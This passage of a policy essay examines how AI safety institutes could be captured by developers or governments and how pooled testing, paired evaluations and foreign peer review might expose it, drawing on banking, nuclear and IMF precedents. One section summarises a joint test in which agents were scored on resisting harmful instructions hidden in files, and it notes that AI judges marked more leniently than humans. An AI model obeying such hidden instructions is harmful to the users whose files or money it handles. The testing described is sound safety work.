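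An inspector could do most of the checking after publication, on four of the 16 files chosen at random, which would take 40 days of staff time. If officials hid one serious finding a year and the inspector always recognised it when checking that file, the chance of discovery within three years would be about 58 per cent (1 − 0.75³). Also checking every file in which a developer or minister had asked for a substantial change would make discovery more likely in the cases that matter most.

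Each additional person who can read about an unreleased model's weaknesses could leak them. Five security-cleared reviewers working at the institute's offices would be safer than 60 experts with copies on their laptops. The reviewers could also work under legal duties of confidentiality, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do, which would help answer developers who might object to outsiders seeing their secrets.

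A small group is easier to influence, particularly if the institute's director picks its members. In Britain, a Commons committee could approve appointments to a panel of five, and the panel could send its report to Parliament without permission from the director or a minister. In the United States, the GAO would be a safer choice than the Commerce Department's inspector general to examine White House pressure on CAISI, because the president can't dismiss the GAO's head at will. The GAO would have to hire or borrow people who understand AI testing, and it would be competing with developers for them.

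## Can institutes protect one another by testing together?

Pooled testing, in which institutes from several countries test the same model and share methods, results or access, could make capture harder. A second institute can find what the first missed or played down, which an overseer might not find in the first institute's files. A developer that shut out one institute would still face testing by the others, and readers could compare a softened finding with a partner's version. Small institutes could also borrow skills they can't afford to hire. These benefits shrink if the institutes all depend on the same developers, use the same flawed method or follow the most powerful member.

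### The international network

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network of institutes at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* records that the last place went to Kenya.

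In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the coordinator's job as helping to shape the members' work on measurement. The coordinator can't require a member to test a model or share a result.

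The network's founding document is only a statement of intent, so each member decides what to share, within its secrecy laws and its promises to developers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian institute's advice that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as ways around a model's safeguards. That is sensible for public reports, but a partner institute needs those details to check a result, and the network doesn't appear to have published rules for exchanging them.

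Some pairs of members have also made their own agreements. In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the American and British institutes would share their capabilities, explore staff exchanges and jointly test at least one publicly accessible model. The UK government announced a similar agreement with Australia in May 2026, under which the two institutes will share what they learn about AI capabilities.

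### What the joint exercises tested

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which is open-weight | School mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | The US, the UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Whether models follow safety rules in ten languages | Every member except the US |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Every member except the US |
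| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks | The UK, the EU and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them |

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that in the first exercise, the three institutes tested the same model on the same mathematics questions, and Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent, Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4. The institutes compared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and in the maximum answer length it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. If all three had used Singapore's original software, they would all have reported about 90 per cent and probably never looked for a mistake.

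On the reading test, the American institute's score was more than nine points higher than the British institute's, mainly because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model. In a test for dangerous abilities, a gap like that could make the British institute look lenient when it had only put less work into its instructions.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders of the second exercise. Models in that exercise only had to answer questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents that could use simulated tools, for example to read files or send money. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, or if it finished an innocent task without obeying a harmful instruction hidden in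 a file. The larger model passed 46 per cent of the time on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. The best results in the second exercise were about 99 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

The third exercise also tested whether AI models could mark the agents' work. One AI judge disagreed with human markers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. If all the institutes used the same AI judge, their reports would agree but would tend to make models look safer than they are.

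Nine members took part, but their results were not independent of one another, because Singapore ran the main fraud and data-leak tests and sent the records to the others for marking. The other members could catch a marking error, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking in English, but a fault in how Singapore ran the tests would have affected everyone's results. Sharing work this way helps small institutes, and it brought in skills that larger ones lack. Kenya, for instance, wrote ten fraud tasks.

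None of the published accounts describes a test of an unreleased model. Most of the models tested were open-weight, and Seah and colleagues did not name theirs, so no developer had much reason to object. The American and British institutes did test unreleased models together outside the network's exercises in late 2024, starting with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their tests were separate but complementary, which is closer to what a check on capture requires.

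### When every institute has the same weakness

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far adding institutes can help. Suppose that something silences every institute at once with probability c, and that otherwise each one independently withholds a serious finding with probability a. With n institutes, the public never hears of the finding with probability

c + (1 − c)aⁿ.

If c is 0.1 and a is 0.2, the chance of silence is 28 per cent with one institute, about 14 per cent with two and just over 10 per cent with five. The last three institutes therefore lower it only slightly, and only reducing c would lower it much further.

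When several institutes say nothing about a model, the most likely reason is that they lack access to it. Anthropic shut out nine of the network's ten members when it kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States. Even with the original Mythos, AISI was the only foreign member with access, so no other foreign member could have checked its findings. The network may therefore have only one or two members able to test an important model.

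The United States also has more influence than other members because most leading developers are American. NIST (2026) claimed that the consensus emerging from the network's December 2025 meeting reflected much of CAISI's own work, and promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A government may properly promote its own testing methods, and there is no public evidence that another member changed a finding to please the United States. But U.S. interests include the success of American developers, so the other members should check whether a proposed standard favors those developers.

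In July 2026, the network published its first shared guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. UK AISI says the guide builds on NIST guidance and is meant to make evaluations easier to compare. Common methods make it easier to see when one institute is unusually lenient, but they also spread any mistake to every institute, as Singapore's software would have done. Institutes could get most of the benefits of both shared and independent testing by giving each model a common set of tests and a second set that each institute designs alone.

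### Borrowing another country's institute

Foreign interest in AISI's help grew after it tested Mythos. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI. In November, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

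On 30 November Burnham announced that he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The text from 10 Downing Street does not specify which countries could use them, who would pay or whether AISI would share unpublished results. AISI could use the offer to train foreign testers, who might later find its mistakes. If it only ran tests for other governments, they would all rely on one institute's judgement and access.

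Australian law may come to rely on other countries' institutes. A parliamentary committee suggested letting developers who train models abroad meet Australian requirements through the network. It also heard that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access to AI, even for close allies. According to Piper Alderman, the committee recommended early access for Australian agencies when developers train leading models in Australia. That access would give the Australian institute something to offer its partners.

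The network can't yet do what the committee has in mind, because it doesn't certify models. An Australian law would have to list the institutes whose tests count, specify which risks they must cover and require the developer to show Australia the full results. Otherwise a developer could submit a short summary from the most lenient institute. The Australian regulator could also have its own institute repeat a random sample of the foreign tests.

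### Bank colleges and reactor designs

Bank regulators have pooled their work for decades through supervisory colleges, groups of authorities that oversee the same international bank. The supervisor in the bank's home country usually leads, and supervisors from countries where the bank has large operations share information about its risks. In the EU, members of a college try to agree on how much capital the bank needs. If they can't agree in time, the home supervisor sets the requirement for the banking group as a whole, and the others can set requirements for subsidiaries in their own countries.

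An early college of bank supervisors failed to stop one of the largest bank frauds in history. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its main companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but ran much of its business from London, so no supervisor was clearly responsible for all of it. Supervisors from several countries formed the college in 1987 but closed the bank only in July 1991, after auditors reported widespread fraud. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded in 1992 with a rule that one home authority should supervise each international bank as a whole.

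In a college for AI developers, the United States would usually be the home country. CAISI would lead the group, but White House officials have already ordered it to stop publishing assessments. The other institutes would also have less power than foreign bank supervisors, who can restrict a bank's local business if they distrust the home supervisor. An AI college would at least need to let any member publish its own findings when the lead institute did not.

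Nuclear regulators have shared their work without giving one country the lead. The French and American regulators started the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme in 2006, and others later joined. Regulators reviewing the same reactor design compared their analyses and sometimes inspected manufacturers together, but each decided for itself whether to license the reactor.

In November 2009 the nuclear regulators of Britain, Finland and France issued a joint statement about the EPR, a large French-designed reactor. They objected that its safety systems were too closely connected to the systems that ran the plant in normal conditions, so one fault might affect both. The British version later gained a back-up safety system that did not rely on computers. The designer could not easily dismiss an objection shared by three regulators, and it needed a licence from each of them. Institutes could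 also issue joint statements about AI models, but developers would have less reason to respond, and the institutes would have weeks to agree on the wording, while the nuclear regulators had years.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

The best evidence on whether two examiners judge the same company equally strictly comes from American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied state-chartered banks, which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting, usually every 12 or 18 months. A 1994 law sets the schedule, which does not depend on a bank's health. Federal examiners were therefore no more likely than state examiners to arrive in a bad year, and the researchers could compare the ratings each gave the same bank. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* notes that the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets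 from 1996 to 2010.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, although both applied the same rules. State examiners partly offset these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, which leave the most room for judgement. After federal examinations, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital.

Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were lenient compared with federal ones, and a bank with a larger gap between its state and federal ratings was more likely to fail later. That doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures, but it counts against the idea that state examiners were right to be gentler because they knew local banks better.

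Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Examiners were softer when local unemployment was high, and when their agencies lacked money and trained staff. An earlier version of the paper (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) attributed some of the differences between states to regulatory capture. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an official who wants to protect local jobs will often make the same decision as one who wants to protect local banks. CAISI could be lenient with American developers for similar reasons, even if no one offered its staff a favour.

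### Two institutes, one model

Two institutes could improve on this comparison by testing the same model at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues describe simultaneous assignment as the ideal experiment, but they studied alternating examinations because a 1994 law had created them. Before that law, both examiners inspected the banks in every period, and the researchers found that supervision became more lenient once they began alternating. Taking turns would save institutes money, but it might also weaken their tests.

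AISI and CAISI, for example, could each get the same version of a model, with the same safeguards removed and the same number of days to test it. They would agree beforehand on the risks to cover and a scale from 1 (little danger) to 5 (severe danger), but otherwise choose their own methods. Neither would see the other's work or discuss its conclusions with the developer. Each would file its grade and draft report with an outside body, such as a national auditor, before they compared results. They could then correct mistakes, but the original grades would stay on record.

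Some disagreement between institutes would be due to luck. In the network's cybersecurity exercise, one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks in one set, solving each of the 45 on some attempts and failing it on others. Two honest institutes that gave the model one attempt at each task could easily have reported different abilities. Uncertainty about the models' success rates fell little after about five attempts, so five would be a reasonable minimum for similar tests.

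Suppose the institutes test 40 models and disagree on 24, and CAISI gives the milder grade in 18 of those 24. If neither institute were generally stricter, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. CAISI would then almost certainly be the more lenient of the two, but AISI might be the one that was wrong. To find out, the institutes could look at what happened after release, as the bank study did, and check whether models with disputed grades later caused more serious incidents.

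Comparing the institutes' grades across developers would reveal more. If CAISI graded both American and Chinese models more leniently than AISI did, the likely cause would be a difference in method. If it were more lenient only with American models, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a bias towards American developers. AISI, as a British institute, might also be biased against companies whose success brings Britain few jobs.

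Testing 40 models twice would be expensive and could take years. The institutes could instead choose a quarter of the models by lottery to test twice, and tell each developer only after it had supplied its model to the first institute. Developers would have to agree to this in advance, or a law would have to require it. Outsiders would learn less about any one developer, but neither institute could predict which of its reports the other would check.

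Publishing two reports also lets the developer quote the milder one. Agarwal and colleagues warn of a similar effect in banking, where a lenient regulator weakens a strict one's control. The institutes should therefore publish both grades on the same day and explain any difference in a joint note, so that a developer can't advertise one result before the public has seen the other.

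## Does peer review by foreign regulators expose capture?

Two institutes that test the same model can compare their results, but neither can see how the other chose its tests or why it dropped a finding. In a regulator peer review, officials from other countries or an international body examine the regulator itself rather than the reactors, banks or AI models it oversees. These reviewers don't answer to the regulator's ministers and rarely want jobs with the local companies it regulates, so they might notice a bias that people in that country have got used to. However, the main review programmes for nuclear regulators and financial supervisors have both missed serious problems.

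### How nuclear regulators review one another

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has offered its Integrated Regulatory Review Service since 2006. A government must request a review and chooses which activities it covers. The regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. Reviewers, most of them senior regulators from other countries, read its answers, then spend a week or two interviewing staff and watching an inspection. In their report, they recommend changes where the regulator falls short of the standards, suggest smaller improvements and praise good practices. ISPRA (2016), then Italy's nuclear regulator, described turning its self-assessment into an action plan, which a follow-up mission would check some years later.

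The IAEA describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other. Regulators are more likely to invite reviewers who come to learn, but such reviewers have less reason to suspect that their hosts are hiding something.

### What the reviewers told Japan

Ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French nuclear regulator, reviewed Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in June 2007. NISA was attached to the economy ministry's energy agency, which promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) nevertheless concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as IAEA standards required, and suggested only that the law could make this independence clearer. Five years later, a Japanese parliamentary commission found that the industry had captured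 its regulators.

The 2007 team noticed several of the weaknesses that later looked like signs of capture, but interpreted them differently. The reviewers worried that moving officials around the economy ministry would deprive NISA of expertise, not that it might make the officials lenient. They also noted that Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than its plants were designed to withstand, so companies took precautions voluntarily, but they only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. They more firmly recommended clarifying the confused division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission.

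The team even had the impression that NISA overruled power companies instead of listening to them, and encouraged the two sides to build more mutual trust. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later finding of capture, because a regulator can be overbearing about paperwork and still let companies avoid expensive safety work. But someone who read only the 2007 report might have worried that NISA was too hard on the industry.

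Japan had not asked for a follow-up mission by the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The IAEA's 2007 advice to Japan about independence was worded much more mildly than its advice after the accident, although The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (June 2011) claimed that the advice was the same. The 2007 reviewers also criticised NISA's inspections, but a Japanese regulator quoted in the Associated Press report *IAEA* (2016) said Japan never acted on that criticism.

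In January 2016 a team of 24 reviewed NISA's replacement, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016) reported that the team found the authority independent and transparent but short of technical competence. The team also asked Japan to change the law to allow better inspections, which the Diet did in 2017. A follow-up mission checked Japan's progress in January 2020, and its leader said Japan had made "considerable headway", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. The new inspection system began that April.

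The reviewers therefore seem to have had more influence the second time. Fukushima probably explains much of the difference, because the new authority needed to show that it had broken with the past. The 2016 team also didn't bring about the authority's independence, which the Diet had written into law four years earlier.

The IAEA has its own conflict of interest. Its founding statute requires it to expand the peaceful use of atomic energy, so it promotes the industry whose regulators it reviews.

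### How the IMF reviews financial supervisors

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program in 1999, after a series of financial crises. The program examines a country's banks and markets and the officials who supervise them. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019) explains that IMF staff usually lead the assessment teams, which typically include outside experts. A team estimates how banks would cope with a recession or another shock, and may compare the country's supervision with international standards. It gives the authorities its findings in confidence, then writes a report for the IMF's executive board.

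At first, countries could refuse IMF assessments of their financial sectors. Bretton Woods Project's *Evaluation of IMF finance assessments* (2006) noted that 20 to 25 per cent of "systemically important" countries had not yet had one, and that countries could choose whether to publish theirs. The United States completed its first only in 2010, two years after its banking crisis spread around the world. That September, the IMF made the assessments compulsory for the 25 largest financial sectors. It extended the list to 29 in 2013 and to 47 in 2021, with 32 to be assessed every five years and the others every ten.

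### Ireland and Iceland before their banks failed

In 2006 an IMF team updated its assessment of the financial system in Ireland, where banks had lent heavily against rapidly rising property prices. The team concluded that the outlook was "positive" and that banks had enough capital to cover a range of shocks. The IMF's *Public Information Notice* reported that the Fund's directors welcomed the findings. IMF staff warned about the overheated property market but did not press for stricter rules than the Irish authorities had already proposed. Ireland had to guarantee its banks' debts in September 2008 and eventually put about €64 billion into them.

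Patrick Honohan, then governor of Ireland's central bank, reported in 2010 that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, much as David Beim found at the New York Fed. Foreign reviewers had visited Dublin while this was happening but had not warned about it.

The assessment of Iceland came even closer to the crisis. By 2008 Iceland's banks had grown to almost ten times the size of its economy. The IMF's update, dated 19 August, said stress tests suggested the system was resilient, but the summary in the IMF's *Iceland* (2008) also warned that the banks' capital "may not provide adequate buffers". Another IMF report that month, on Iceland's whole economy, was much more alarming.

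The IMF's board finished discussing both reports on 10 September, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *The International Monetary Fund publishes reports on Iceland* (2008). Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in early October. The IMF published the reports on 8 December, too late for the warnings to help the banks' customers. But publishing them earlier might have set off the panic sooner.

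One problem was that the banks' accounts were misleading. The IMF's *Iceland*, a later evaluation, found that lending between the banks and companies connected to them had helped hide bad loans. But reviewers could have learned more from the information they had. *Of Runes and Sagas*, an IMF working paper that used Iceland as an example, argued that even basic stress tests could reveal the main risks if they assumed severe enough shocks.

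### Why the IMF's reviewers were too polite

*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Wagner, 2010), a background paper for the IMF's own evaluation office, examined why these assessments gave so little warning. Reports on rich countries tended to begin with reassurance before mentioning any risk. Wagner quotes an earlier IMF review suggesting that reviewers may have wanted "to avoid conflict with national officials".

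IMF staff could be blunt with less powerful countries. They grew increasingly alarmed about Latvia from 2004, and their reports identified risks there that IMF teams had missed in Britain and the United States. Wagner attributed some of this failure to what she called intellectual capture. Staff admired American and British finance so much that in 2007 they contrasted Canada's cautious banks with more profitable American ones. Canada's banking system then proved one of the strongest in the crisis. This looks like the cultural capture that James Kwak described, except that here the reviewers adopted the industry's view.

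The reviewers also lacked independent evidence. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund had largely relied on the American, British and euro area authorities' own assessments of their financial sectors. Fund staff did not have the authorities' data on individual banks, and probably could not have analysed it in depth if they had.

The programme has since improved. In 2019 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office judged that assessments of the most important financial sectors were high-quality, though no major crisis had yet tested the reforms. Many officials told the office that they learned less from each new assessment and found the work burdensome. American officials doubted they would learn much, but thought it worth taking part so that other important countries would be assessed too.

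### When Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen

Large American audit firms used to review one another every three years, overseen by the accountant-funded Public Oversight Board. In early January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen announced that Deloitte & Touche had approved Andersen's quality controls. About a week later, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. It stopped auditing public companies that August.

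The reviews left out audits that had led to lawsuits, so Deloitte did not judge the Enron audit. Andersen's controls might also have been well designed and followed in most of its offices. But no large firm had failed one of these reviews in almost 25 years. Each firm knew a rival would soon review its work, so a harsh reviewer risked harsh treatment in return. A scandal at one firm could also damage public trust in all of them.

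Nuclear regulators have a weaker version of the same problem. The head of the French regulator led the 2007 mission to Japan, a year after his own agency had hosted the first full review. There is no evidence that this influenced him. Regulators in different countries don't compete for clients, but they depend on each other for information and favourable reviews, and an accident in one country can turn voters against nuclear power in another.

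### What would make a review worth having?

A favourable review is weak evidence that a regulator is independent if captured regulators can usually get one. Suppose an observer sees a 20 per cent chance that a regulator is captured, and that 80 per cent of captured regulators and 95 per cent of honest regulators get a favourable review. A favourable review should lower the observer's estimate only to about 17 per cent. If better review methods meant that only 30 per cent of captured regulators got a favourable review, the estimate would fall to about 7 per cent.

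Access to the regulator's files would probably do the most to help foreign reviewers expose capture. In 2007, a random sample of correspondence at NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, might have shown reviewers that the agency already knew a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. Documents the regulator selects and staff interviews with managers present are much less likely to reveal anything so embarrassing.

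Reviews also need to be compulsory, because a captured regulator can otherwise decline one or choose a narrow scope. EU law has partly done this since 2009 by requiring governments to invite an international review of their nuclear regulators at least every ten years.

Publishing a review makes its findings harder for a government to ignore, but reviewers may be less candid if they expect the public to read them. Wagner found that, with few exceptions, IMF staff raised much the same concerns in private as in public, which gives little support to that worry.

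Even an accurate review can fail if nobody acts on it. In May 2007 an IMF team expressed concern about the borrowing and foreign risks of Switzerland's two largest banks and recommended closer supervision of both. The IMF's main report on the Swiss economy that year left out the recommendation, and in October 2008 the government had to rescue UBS, one of the two banks. If reviewers make a follow-up visit, the authorities at least have to explain what they did.

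Foreign reviewers can challenge a powerful government. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, and the government cited national security. A working group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviews how its members enforce their laws against foreign bribery, and no member can veto publication of the report on its own enforcement. The group criticised the decision and sent a team back to Britain. It demanded new legislation in a report published in October 2008, and Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. The group couldn't reopen the case. British reformers had wanted a new law for years, but the group's repeated criticism made further delay embarrassing.

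### A review for AI safety institutes

No one appears to have published a proposal for this kind of peer review of AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office. The closest idea is probably a 2023 proposal by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues for an international organisation to certify countries whose AI regulation meets common standards. Such certification would check a country's rules, but not whether its testers had become too friendly with developers. The following sketch is therefore inferred from the nuclear, financial and audit reviews.

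Every three years, six reviewers would each spend ten working days at an institute, 60 in all. The 24 people who reviewed Japan's regulator for 12 days in 2016 spent a total of 288 days on it. An extra review would start if a minister stopped an institute from publishing. The reviewers would read a random sample of test files, plus every file in which a developer or minister had asked for a substantial change, and would interview testers without their managers present.

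| Question | Records that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which models did the institute request but receive late or not at all? | Its requests and the developers' replies |
| Who has told it not to test or publish something? | Written instructions and notes of calls and meetings |
| Which risks did testers want to examine but leave out? | Early test plans and private interviews |
| Does it treat domestic and foreign developers alike? | Test budgets, draft reports and publication dates for each |
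| Which of its conclusions rest only on a developer's word? | The evidence behind a sample of findings |
| Did staff test a company they later joined? | Staff assignments and dates of job offers |
| What happened to the previous review's recommendations? | The institute's action plan and evidence of each change |

The institute would have ten working days to correct factual errors in the reviewers' report, and the reviewers would then publish it without needing anyone's permission. They would return a year later to report on what the institute had changed.

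Choosing the reviewers would be difficult. AISI's testers understand CAISI's work better than almost anyone, but they depend on the same developers and on the American government, which has already interrupted their access to models. A British reviewer who accused CAISI of favouring OpenAI could put AISI's own work at risk. Four of the six reviewers should therefore come from outside the institutes, for example a bank examiner, a nuclear inspector, a national auditor and an academic expert on testing. The other two could be testers from different countries who own no shares in AI developers and agree not to work for one for a year. A body such as the OECD could choose the panel, so that the host and its closest partners don't.

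Some of CAISI's tests are classified, and the American government would be unlikely to show them to foreigners. Security-cleared reviewers from allied countries might see some of them. The panel could publish how many files it was refused and the reason given for each. If the government classified everything, the review would be almost useless, but readers would at least know that the panel had not found CAISI free of capture.

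The United States might refuse peer review. But American officials tolerated the IMF's assessments partly so that other countries would have them too, and they may come to want the same for AI. If Australia accepts tests by foreign institutes, for example, American developers will care whether those institutes test them fairly.

Britain could start by inviting a review of AISI and agreeing beforehand to the panel's access, the publication date and the follow-up visit. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and any government that plans to rely on it could require such a review first.
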